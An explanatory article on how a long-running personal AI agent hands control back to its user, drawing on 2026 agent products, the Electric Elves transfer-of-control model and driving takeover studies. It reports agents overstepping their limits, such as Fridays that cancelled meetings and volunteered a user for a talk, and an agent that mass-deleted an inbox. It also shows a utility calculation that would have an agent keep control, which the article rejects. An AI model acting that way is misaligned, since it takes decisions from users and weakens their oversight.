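# Handing control back from a long-running personal agent to its user

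## What has to pass back when a person takes over from a personal agent

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's accounts and services over weeks or months, often without a prompt. It can read the mail overnight, find a bill, prepare the payment and check a week later that the money arrived. Sooner or later the person wants some or all of this work back, or has to take it back because something has gone wrong or the service is ending. This return of control is called a handback. Stopping the agent is not enough, because after months of delegation it has made arrangements with landlords, clinics and airlines that continue after the software stops running.

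### Personal agents at the end of 2026

Three large companies released such agents to the public in 2026. Meta announced Muse on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, keeps working after the user closes the app, makes suggestions unprompted and can negotiate on the user's behalf. It asks before it sends an email or buys something. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and Muse does not ask again before lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Meta's executives told Axios they designed it this way because people who must approve every small step may start approving by reflex.

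OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it calls "always-on agents" (*Introducing dots*). When the user is busy elsewhere, a dot uses read-only tools to look through the user's connected apps for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he had approved it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription and to Europe on 2 December. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and a new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect background work.

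Google's agent, Gemini Spark, works from tasks and schedules. A schedule can start at a set hour or after an event such as a flight delay. According to Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark should ask before it sends messages, changes the user's data, buys things or submits web forms. The page also warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which people run on their own hardware, connect to their mail, calendar and files, and then largely leave alone.

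A personal agent usually reads, prepares and suggests unprompted, and asks before it spends or sends. The user gives these approvals one at a time, over months, and each covers a single action, so a user who has approved everything important can still lose track of what was agreed. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer let Muse find a message he had missed, edited the reply with the agent and had it sent. Someone who works this way knows about the reply that day, but may not remember six months later what they promised in it, and approving it did not tell them what they would have to do as a result.

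### An invented example

Dana, a fictional user, wants to take back her affairs, which her agent has run for seven months. Four matters are unfinished.

| Matter | What the agent has done | What is still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease | Accepted a renewal by email | The signature, due on Friday |
| Dentist | Paid the invoice | The insurance claim |
| Monthly transfer | Scheduled it for the 1st | The payment, each month until someone stops it |
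| Flight | Started a subagent that may buy a ticket if the fare drops below $400 | The purchase, or a decision to drop it |

A subagent is another agent that the first one appoints or starts to do part of the work. The acceptance of the lease is a commitment, which is something the agent has promised, accepted or begun in the user's name that others may rely on. The missing signature is an open obligation, the part of a commitment or task that someone still has to carry out. The payment to the dentist is a realised effect, a change already made in the world, which Dana must not repeat by mistake.

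Suppose Dana simply switches the agent off. The Friday deadline passes with the renewal unsigned, though the landlord has an email accepting it. (Whether that email binds her depends in part on apparent authority, the legal rule about what the landlord could reasonably believe.) Nobody files the insurance claim. If she finds the dentist's invoice but no receipt, she may pay it again. The transfer still goes out on the 1st if the agent set it up as a standing order at the bank, but not if the schedule was inside the agent. The subagent watching fares may have its own access and keep running, in which case it can still buy the ticket, but the agent that would have told Dana is gone.

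Suppose the agent carries on while Dana starts acting for herself. She tells the landlord by phone that she would rather move out, and the agent, which has no record of the call, reminds him to expect her signature. She moves her savings to another bank, and the transfer on the 1st overdraws the old account. She buys a ticket for $430, and when the fare drops two days later, the subagent buys another.

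Software can catch some of these collisions. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, a reference page that draws on conference talks and technical documents, explains how a calendar service does it. The agent reads an event and notes its version tag. Dana then edits the event, and the service gives it a new tag. When the agent later tries to change the event, it sends the old tag and asks the service to make the change only if the tags match. Because they don't, the service refuses the change and keeps Dana's edit, and the agent has to read the event again and reconsider. This works because one service holds the authoritative copy of the event and checks every change to it, so the same method can't cover a phone call to a landlord. Even in the calendar, the agent learns from the refusal only that something changed, and it still has to find out what Dana wants now.

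### State, obligations, authority and ability

AI Engineer separates a personal agent's understanding of the person, its record of unfinished work, and its authority to act, because any one of these can be current while the others are out of date. An agent may know correctly that someone prefers afternoon meetings but still have a record of a meeting that is no longer needed, and neither the preference nor the record authorizes it to send an invitation. For a handback, the agent's understanding must cover the user's affairs as well as the user. The list should also include the user's own ability to do the work, although no agent stores it.

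Knowledge of the current state is the most obvious of the four. Researchers who study pilots and drivers use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. For Dana, that means seeing the email to the landlord, recognising it as an acceptance, and knowing that Friday matters. A person who no longer follows a process because automation runs it is out of the loop. Dana can be out of the loop on her lease even if she once tapped "approve".

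Meta promises a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and Google shows completed, current and planned steps for each task. Such records help with perceiving but less with understanding, because after seven months Dana would face a very long list of accurate entries, most about matters that closed long ago.

A record of finished and planned actions can also miss open obligations altogether. It includes the insurance claim only if the agent planned to file one. If the agent treated the dentist as a bill to pay, the record looks complete and Dana loses the reimbursement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), part of a report by researchers on autonomous agents, recommends that systems track responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the state of execution, but it reports no test of this proposal. AI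 Engineer recommends that each entry hold the goal, where the matter stands, what it is waiting for, what would complete it, and when to look at it next. The entry should also show whether it is waiting for information or for permission. The lease entry would read roughly: stay in the flat; renewal accepted; waiting for Dana's signature; complete when the landlord has the signed copy; check before Friday.

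Authority covers accounts, credentials and standing permissions, and it comes back in an odd way. Dana never lost the right to use her own bank account. What she needs is for the agent's access to end, along with the access of anything the agent started. AI Engineer lists several requests that users might easily confuse:

- Cancelling a task stops the work that remains in it. It does not reverse completed effects, and unrelated tasks continue.
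- Disconnecting an account ends future access through that connection. It does not necessarily remove information the agent has kept, or stop work already under way.
- Withdrawing a whole responsibility has to reach future triggers and pending approvals as well, and it fails if some other route can grant the same authority again.

If the agent opened an account with her insurer, Dana also needs the login. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address so that users can forward messages to it. If other people start writing to that address, some of a user's correspondence will be outside the user's own mailbox, and a handback will have to include it.

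Finally, the user needs the ability to take over the task. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent can complete a task without improving the user's understanding of it, and they want evaluations to measure whether people's knowledge and skills persist once the assistance ends. They also note that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks context, time or expertise. A good briefing can supply context, and an early one can leave enough time, but neither can do much about expertise. For Dana this is probably the smallest of the four problems, since filing a dental claim is more tedious than difficult. It would be a larger problem for someone whose agent had negotiated every contract of a small business for years.

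### Planned, sudden, partial and final handbacks

How much of this can pass back depends on the circumstances. In a planned return, the user chooses the date. Dana might announce on Monday that she will run her own affairs from the end of the month. The agent can then finish what is nearly done, start nothing new, and write a handover brief. This is a short account of the current state of affairs, open obligations and risks for whoever takes over. The agent also remains available to answer questions, which may be as useful as the brief.

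A sudden takeover allows none of that preparation. In the small, routine case on Google's help page, the user opens the browser that Spark is working in, clicks "Take over task", does a few steps by hand and gives control back. Spark may ask the user to do this when a site requires a password or payment details. According to the page as it stood in August 2026, pressing the Stop button in Chrome's side panel ended the web browsing, but Gemini would then try to work out how to continue, possibly in a separate browser on a remote computer or with a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user had to press Stop in Spark's own text box. A worried user could easily press the first button and think they had cancelled the task.

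An in-flight action is one that has started but not finished when the user says stop. If Dana presses Stop while the subagent is paying for the flight, the purchase may or may not go through, and the agent may be unable to report which. AI Engineer advises checking with the service on the receiving end before repeating anything, so Dana should check with the airline for a booking before she buys a ticket herself.

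In a partial return, the user takes back one area and leaves the rest with the agent. The products' settings support this fairly well. Spark users can pause a single schedule, and Muse users can let the agent read their mail without letting it send any. But a person's affairs do not divide as neatly as the settings do. If Dana takes back control of her money but leaves travel with the agent, the $400 ticket belongs to both areas, and someone has to decide whether the agent's earlier permission to buy it still applies.

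The fourth case is the end of the service, where Google's page describes two outcomes that a user might well confuse. When a user turns Spark off, tasks and schedules pause, and Google deletes the data saved in the remote browser, including sign-in details. If the user turns Spark on again, the paused work resumes automatically. If Dana's transfer had been a Spark schedule, she could restart it in spring just by turning Spark on to look something up. When a user cancels the subscription that includes Spark, schedules also pause, but tasks in progress run to the end. The user loses access to Spark and its tasks, so a task could finish after its owner has lost the usual place to watch it.

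### Evidence from other kinds of handover

In early December 2026 both Muse and Dots had been on the market for less than three months, so no ordinary customer could yet have taken back seven months of affairs from either. AI Engineer lists complete withdrawal, across credentials, triggers, pending approvals and effects already under way, among the field's open problems. Evidence is available from other kinds of handover, which have been studied for much longer. Driving researchers measure how many seconds a driver needs to resume control from an automated car. Studies of airline cockpits examine pilots' awareness and skill after long stretches of automation. Hospitals have tested what a written note should contain when one team passes its patients to the next, which bears on both the state of affairs and the open obligations. Legal rules cover what a landlord may assume when a human agent's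 authority ends. Tests of AI agents' memory, and incidents such as an agent's mass deletion of its user's inbox, are closer to the subject but recent.

Dana's handover differs from those in cars and hospitals mainly in timescale. Handovers in cars take seconds and those in hospitals take minutes or hours, while Dana's follows months of the agent's work. A driver who looks up after ten minutes of automated driving can see most of what matters through the windscreen. A doctor coming on shift knows the work and can usually still reach the colleague who is leaving. Dana cannot see what her landlord expects by looking up, and she is about to switch off the agent, the only party that followed the whole correspondence. But she rarely has to act as fast as a driver. With the lease, for example, she has until Friday. A takeover time from a driving simulator is therefore almost no help in estimating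 how long she needs. Findings about what people overlook when they resume control, or about what a successor needs in writing, are more likely to apply to her, but they come from gaps much shorter than her seven months.

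## A formal model of transferring decisions, and the office assistants it was built for

The closest early precedent for a personal agent is Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. From June to December 2000, ten members of a research group there each had a software agent that ran day and night. They called each agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, ordered lunch, and bid for its user in auctions that decided who would give the next research talk. It tracked the user with a GPS receiver on a Palm handheld and posted the user's location on a web page.

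*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system and the mathematics developed for it. In adjustable autonomy, an agent changes how much it decides for itself, passing some decisions to a person and sometimes taking them back. Friday needed this because it often lacked information about where its user was or what the user intended, and it could not keep interrupting the user to ask. A handback covers a whole set of affairs, but many of the open matters in it require a decision of this kind while someone else waits for the answer.

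### Ask and wait, or decide alone

When a decision came up, the first version of Friday asked its user what to do and whether it should decide such cases alone in future. It learned two decision trees, which are sets of nested if-then rules, from the answers. One was for choosing the action and the other for deciding whether to ask first.

Early tests looked promising, but once Friday had asked its user for a decision, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while the missing person's agent waited for a reply. The team therefore set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. Performance improved, but round-the-clock use then produced four failures that the team called dramatic. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting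 when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, again after the time limit passed.

The time-outs failed because Friday learned nothing new about the decision during five minutes of silence, so it was no better able to decide than when it had asked. The 50 delays were a different sort of error. Friday correctly followed a learned rule each time, but the rule didn't account for the inconvenience to everyone else at the meeting.

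Earlier work had mostly avoided the problem by assuming that people answer. LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz built in the late 1990s, chose between acting, doing nothing and asking, based on how likely the user was to have a particular goal. As Scerri and colleagues point out, LookOut did not allow for a user who fails to reply in time. The best choice can change when waiting for a reply causes harm.

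### Planning for silence

Their remedy is the transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance and follows until somebody makes the decision. It has three kinds of step:

- A: the agent decides.
- H: the human gets the decision.
- D: the agent changes the arrangement with other people to buy time, for instance by moving a meeting.

Numbers in brackets are time limits. The version of Friday that cancelled the weekly meeting followed H(5)A, which means "ask, wait five minutes, then decide alone". Under ADH, an agent tries to decide, arranges for more time if it can't, and then asks its user.

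To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate their expected utility, the average value of the result once each possible outcome has been weighted by its probability. If one person holds the decision throughout, the formula is

$$EU=\int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl[EQ(t)-W(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$. $EQ(t)$ is the expected quality of the decision, which combines the chance of getting it right with the harm of getting it wrong. $W(t)$ is the harm caused by waiting until then, such as colleagues' wasted time. This harm never decreases, and it stops growing at some deadline, when the damage is complete. The integral adds up the results for all possible reply times. If control moves between parties, each period of control gets its own integral.

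A D step at time $\Delta$ gains an amount of time $v$ and has a price $c$. For a reply after that step, the value in the brackets becomes

$$EQ(t)-W(\Delta)-\bigl[W(t-v)-W(\Delta-v)\bigr]-c$$

The cost that built up before the request, $W(\Delta)$, remains. After the request, cost grows at the rate it did a time $v$ earlier. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes of waiting add only as much cost as they would have 15 minutes before the meeting.

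In the model, the agent should plan to take a decision back if the expected loss from waiting longer will at some point exceed the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If losses from waiting don't accelerate and the user is equally likely to answer at any moment, this never happens, so the agent should leave the decision with the user once it has handed it over. A D step is worth including when it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes itself. No number of D steps is best in general, because for any number there is a possible situation where exactly that many is optimal.

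For a small office meeting with the user at her desk, the model scored deciding alone at 14.8, asking and then deciding at 41.9, and asking and waiting forever at −277. With the user away from the department, asking and waiting forever scored about −60 million. That absurd figure comes from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies means more than the gaps between their scores.

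### Two more days for Dana's lease

Suppose it is Wednesday evening, Dana's landlord needs the signed renewal by Friday evening, and her agent has just passed her the decision. A decision from Dana by the deadline earns 100 points, and missing the deadline loses 100. Asking the landlord for two more days subtracts 10 points for lost goodwill, and we assume for now that he is certain to agree. Dana is equally likely to reply at any moment and takes two days on average, about as long as the Electric Elves users took to decide whether they wanted to give a talk.

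The chance that she has not replied after $t$ days is then $e^{-t/2}$. That is 37% after two days and 13.5% after four.

| Strategy | Expected loss from a missed deadline | Expected cost of asking the landlord | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H: ask Dana and wait | 36.8 | 0 | 63.2 |
| DH: ask the landlord for two days now, then ask Dana | 13.5 | 10 | 76.5 |
| HDH: ask Dana, and ask the landlord on Friday only if she is silent | 13.5 | 3.7 | 82.8 |

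Asking the landlord for more time and then waiting for Dana is better than only waiting. Waiting until Friday to ask is better still, because 63% of the time the agent doesn't need to ask at all. But this assumes the landlord will be as agreeable on Friday evening as on Wednesday. If a last-minute request carries a penalty of more than about 27 points, the agent should ask early.

How useful the two extra days are depends heavily on how quickly Dana usually replies. If she takes six hours or less on average, she will almost certainly reply by Friday without the extension, so it gains nearly nothing. If she takes a month on average, the extension only lowers the chance of missing the deadline from 94% to 88%, which gains 6 points but loses 10. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their example, where gaining time helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very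 high.

The least realistic assumption here is that the landlord will certainly agree. In the office model a D step always takes effect, and the other attendees were colleagues whose own agents passed on the new time, but a landlord can refuse. If the request loses 10 points whatever he answers, it is worth making on Wednesday only if the chance that he agrees is above 43%. He also has an email accepting the renewal, so asking for more time may make him think Dana is wavering. If he agrees, the agent has made another promise in her name (a decision by Sunday), which has to go into the handover brief.

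Even so, asking other people for more time seems sensible in a planned handback. The agent knows which deadlines fall before Dana is likely to get to them, and those people are used to hearing from it. The meeting that was moved 50 times is a good reason for the agent to ask only once and to request enough time.

### The model inside a working agent

The team implemented the strategies with a Markov decision process, which describes a problem as a set of states, the actions possible in each state, the probabilities of what happens next, and the resulting rewards and penalties. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every state. Friday's states for a meeting recorded, among other things, who held the decision, whether that person had answered, where the user was, and how close it was to the meeting time. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because the team had divided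 time very finely.

In each state Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting, or announce that its user would or wouldn't attend. Contacting the user by phone carried a larger penalty than opening a dialog box on a workstation. The penalty for delaying a meeting rose with each delay and was infinite for the fourth, so Friday never delayed a meeting a fourth time. For one class of meetings, the resulting plan was to ask the user, wait if no answer came, and then delay the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again.

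Users wanted a more direct say in this, so the team let them set constraints that forbade or required an action or a state. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and some forbade any autonomous action in certain situations, such as when they were in their own office at the time of a meeting. The agent ranked any plan that violated a prohibition below every plan that did not, however high its expected utility. Combining all users' constraints gave the team ten, which removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version they tested. No individual user was able or willing to supply that many, and even with all ten, Friday still had many possible plans.

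The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. The agents chose the speaker in five of seven auctions. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated any of the four failures after the change of method, and that the remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too soon.

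This is decent evidence that an agent can plan transfers of control in daily use for months, but weaker evidence that it needed the full model to do so. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, and no comparable group used a simpler rule over the same period. For closing the auctions, the team later found that three lines of code implementing "ask, then decide" gave nearly the same timing as the Markov decision process when they ran both on the logged bids. This fits their theory that one fixed strategy is enough when circumstances hardly vary. Circumstances varied far more for meetings. In a separate simulation with randomly generated decision makers and costs, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases.

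The researchers varied the cost of changing a meeting and counted the states in which Friday's plan was to ask its user. To their surprise, Friday asked most at middling costs and acted more autonomously when the cost was very low or very high. When the cost is low, a wrong decision does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very high, Friday can be confident that leaving the meeting where it is will be best. In between, it is unsure and needs the user's judgement. These counts describe states in a computed plan and do not measure how often anyone was interrupted. But they suggest that the number of questions Dana gets would depend partly on how patient her landlord and her insurer are, which she may not know.

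### What the team had not expected

The project's original subject was coordination among software agents. Eight years later, *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) looked back at what had gone wrong and reported that privacy, office social norms and adjustable autonomy itself had all emerged as problems the researchers had not anticipated. The privacy problem is easy to understand, since each Friday continually published its user's whereabouts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 44* now lists the project as a case of assistants that violated their users' privacy and could not follow the office's social norms. *Beyond the Elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) reports that a sister project's travel-monitoring agents did not work out as planned at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

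People also changed their habits to suit the agents. Scerri and colleagues describe some users who preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. After December 2000 the user group shrank as people relocated and students graduated. The researchers could have studied what it took for these people to run their own calendars again after half a year with a Friday, but they did not.

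### Language-model agents and months of absence

About 25 years later, researchers on multi-agent systems want to revive this work. Mirsky and colleagues propose using transfer-of-control models to govern when a language-model agent acts, asks for information, seeks permission or returns control. These models would have to account for things Friday's designers could largely ignore, such as uncertainty about what a software tool will do and whether its effects are reversible. The researchers also warn that a guarantee proved for a formal model may fail when an agent misreads language or lacks information. An agent with a rule against signing contracts could break it by accepting a renewal by email, without recognising that the email may amount to a contract.

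Scale is another difficulty. Electric Elves applied adjustable autonomy to four kinds of decision, and its developers could list the states for each. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) notes that general-purpose agents can do many more things than earlier assistants, and that their actions are harder to anticipate. Nobody could list the states of Dana's correspondence in advance. A language model would have to estimate the reply times, costs and decision quality for each matter as it came up, and errors in these estimates could matter a lot. Small changes to most of Friday's settings made little difference to its plans, but varying the value of holding a meeting without the user sometimes changed them sharply.

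The formula also assumes that nobody has made the decision yet, but a user who takes over may find the action half done. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that a takeover control works well only if the system handles actions already in progress, whether by aborting at once, finishing the current step or rolling back. The office model has no term for any of this, though Scerri and colleagues mention, as future work, letting an agent decide while the user keeps the option to reverse the decision.

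A final handback also removes the step Friday relied on most, in which the agent decides if the user stays silent. Nearly all good strategies in the office ended with this step, A. Suppose Dana's agent may sign the lease itself when the extended deadline arrives, and that its decision is worth 40 points because it does not know whether she would rather move out. Adding that last step to DH raises the expected utility from 76.5 to 81.9. Once Dana has ended the agent's authority, every strategy has to end with her. The lease then depends more on how soon she replies and on any extra time the landlord allows.

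The example also set the quality of Dana's decision at 100. Friday's designers assumed that any answer a user gave was correct, which was reasonable when the question was whether someone could reach a meeting by 3:15. But after seven months, Dana may not know that the rent has gone up or what the agent conceded in return for new windows. She can still answer "yes, sign" within a minute, and under the model that would be a prompt, good decision.

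Lowering Dana's score to reflect the absence creates a different problem. Say her decision is now worth 60, and the agent's is worth 70 because it followed the whole negotiation. Asking the landlord for time and then asking Dana comes to 36.5, so the agent should keep control of the lease and decide at once. The calculation would also favor the agent in most other matters it has handled for long enough. An agent that transferred control only when this raised expected utility would be least likely to do so after the longest delegations, when the user has the most to recover. So a request to take back control has to override the calculation, as the constraints in Electric Elves did. Mirsky and colleagues similarly write that greater autonomy for the agent should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen.

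The formula allows for a better answer, because $EQ(t)$ can change over time. If Dana gets the correspondence along with the question, her decision on Saturday may be much better than one made on Wednesday. The delay would then improve the decision as well as the chance of getting one. But the agent would need a way to tell whether she had read and understood the material, which a reply alone does not show.

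Finally, the model handles only one decision in isolation. The paper acknowledges this, and notes that a user who is passed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Dana has four open matters. If receiving them together slows her average reply from two days to eight, the chance that she answers about the lease by Friday falls from 63% to 22%. The agent would do better to send her the lease first and hold the insurance claim until the following week, but it can work that out only by planning the four matters together.

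## Driving experiments on how long people need to resume control

The calculations for Dana's lease used an invented average of two days for her reply. Nobody has measured how long people take to resume affairs that an agent has run for months, but researchers have often measured how long drivers take to resume control of a car. Carmakers need these measurements because a car that drives itself for only part of a trip has to warn its driver early enough to take over.

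A conditionally automated car drives itself under certain conditions, such as on a motorway with clear lane markings. The driver can read or watch a film during this time, but must take over when the car signals. Most of the experiments take place in simulators, where a late response can't injure anyone.

### From the request to steady steering

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and treated a takeover as a sequence. It begins when the car meets a situation it can't handle, such as a blocked lane. The car issues a takeover request and keeps driving for a limited period, called the time budget. A driver who was watching a film puts it away, looks at the road and makes a first conscious input, which researchers commonly define as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal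 by more than 10%. The takeover time runs from the request to that input. The driver then still has to get around the obstacle, and the steering may take a while to settle.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment. Fifty-seven drivers each did nine takeovers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. While the car drove, they watched a blue box change position on a screen and, in the harder versions, pressed a button when it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds the simulator gave three beeps and a text alert, seven seconds before the car would hit an accident ahead. The driver had to take over, change lanes to avoid the accident, and give control back to the car. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of the box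 task, tracked the drivers' eyes, and gave them a questionnaire after every takeover.

They then trained a statistical model to predict how each of 466 takeovers went. Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation. These are associations, since the researchers did not assign anyone a level of awareness, but they suggest that the speed and quality of a response have partly different causes.

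### How quickly drivers respond

In 520 cases from the literature, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. For real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases at four manufacturers, whose individual means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Manufacturers' trial cars usually have trained test drivers who watch the road, which may explain part of the difference. The reviewers warn against applying simulator times directly to real cars.

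Takeover times are also right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take far longer, and a car that allows only the average time gives them too little. The reviewers found 23 factors that influence takeover time, including traffic, fatigue, age and what the driver was doing before. The effect of age is inconsistent. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one of the experiments the reviewers compare and about equally fast in another.

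Most of these experiments require drivers to take over seconds before a potential crash. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) instead let 26 drivers wait until they felt safe. They travelled at 70 mph on a simulated motorway, either monitoring the car or reading, and received requests to take over in ordinary traffic. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who were monitoring and about 6 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

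The slowest response came from a driver who had nothing to read, so a system that predicted slowness from the driver's activity would have missed it. Nothing obliged the drivers to act sooner, so the long times show how people behave when they choose the moment themselves, not how quickly they could have acted. Their situation is closer to Dana's planned return than an emergency lane change is. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns against using time limits from emergency studies for routine handovers. He says drivers who have only seven seconds may swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable when avoiding a crash but dangerous otherwise.

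### Setting the time budget

Seven seconds is nevertheless a common budget in experiments. Recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds, and the reviewers conclude that no fixed number suits everyone. They propose an adaptive budget:

$$\text{time budget}=\text{predicted takeover time}+\text{takeover buffer}$$

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. The reviewers calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten studies, for a total budget of 8.65 seconds.

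Suppose the driver is older and has been reading. In one of the experiments in the review, such drivers took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A fixed budget of seven seconds leaves the average member of this group 2.67 seconds to deal with the obstacle. That is probably too little, since another experiment found that drivers needed at least four seconds at this stage to keep collisions below a preset rate. Under the adaptive rule the budget is 4.33 + 6.00 = 10.33 seconds. A driver who is one standard deviation slower than the group's average uses 6.17 of them and still has 4.16 left. With the fixed budget, the same driver would have 0.83. (The numbers come from different experiments, so they illustrate the rule and don't amount to a design.)

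The six-second buffer is a rough figure. In eight of the ten studies behind it, the recommended budget was the longest the experimenters tested, and two of those eight studies tested only one. The average therefore partly reflects the experimenters' choice of budgets. The rule is also slightly circular, because drivers take longer when they have more time, so a measured takeover time depends on the deadline as well as on what the driver needs. In one experiment, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second budget.

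Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. With a very short budget, drivers overreact or crash. As the budget grows, they have time to look around and their driving improves. Beyond some point, safety stops improving much, while the wait becomes inefficient and drivers may dismiss the request as a false alarm. The reviewers present this as a qualitative pattern that researchers still have to quantify, and they have less evidence for the decline than for the improvement. Most of the experiments they tabulate did not test a budget longer than the one they recommended. The best budget also seems to differ between people, since in one study elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

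Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024), in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, studied what drivers do when they have more time to take over. Their 24 participants answered questions on a phone while the simulated car drove, and then had either 10 or 30 seconds to take over. The estimated probability that they would glance at the road and return to the phone before driving was 11% with 30 seconds and 3% with 10. In a second experiment the phone task was a guessing game, and people who were several questions into a round tended to finish it before they took over. Returning to the phone did not make the driving measurably worse in either experiment, but the road was straight and empty apart from one car ahead.

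### A first input and an understanding of the traffic

A driver can brake within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested how long drivers need to gain that knowledge. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than, or about the same speed as their own.

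Participants counted the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and judged the cars' positions more accurately up to about 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. People apparently work out where the cars are first, and then how they are moving. A driver who wants to change lanes needs to know both, because whether a car some distance behind is dangerous depends on how fast it is approaching.

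The participants also rated whether they had had enough time. They gave longer clips better ratings, but those who felt short of time were not reliably less accurate than the others. This is a reason to doubt that asking people whether they are ready is a good test of readiness.

The task was easier than a real takeover because nobody had to drive, but participants also had to reproduce the whole scene from memory, which made it harder, since a driver could have kept looking. Simulator work gives times of a similar order of magnitude. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016), drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard might appear. According to Lu and colleagues, the drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

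Steady steering can take longer to return than any of the times above. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports on 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes. On another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. On both drives, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to really resume control and 35 to 40 seconds to reach a stable position in the lane. The system gave no advance request to take over, which probably lengthened the first delay.

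Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. When it switched off at regular six-minute intervals, drivers watched the road more steadily and made more of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. But on the other drive, the switch-off was harder to predict and was also designed to happen when the driver was looking away from the road. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of expecting a handover from that of already watching the road.

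Later work on real roads is more reassuring. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023), 20 drivers went through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car with simulated automation. They took over faster with practice, and the after-effects on their driving were close to negligible. This doesn't refute the 40 seconds from Leeds, because congested traffic and non-urgent requests make the test easy. But it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how abrupt and unfamiliar the handover is, both of which a designer can change.

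### When the driver does not respond

A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond no matter how much time the car allows, so the car also needs a plan for that case. UN Regulation 157 sets one for automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and its position in the lane. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties.

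The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. An amendment text that MarkLines reproduces requires a safe handover and a system that can stop the car if the driver does not respond appropriately. Engineers call this stop a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the version adopted in 2020, the car keeps driving for at least ten seconds after the transition demand before the manoeuvre may begin, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. Built-in screens that the driver was using for something else must switch off as soon as the demand begins, though the driver could still keep texting on a phone. The driver can override the system at any time.

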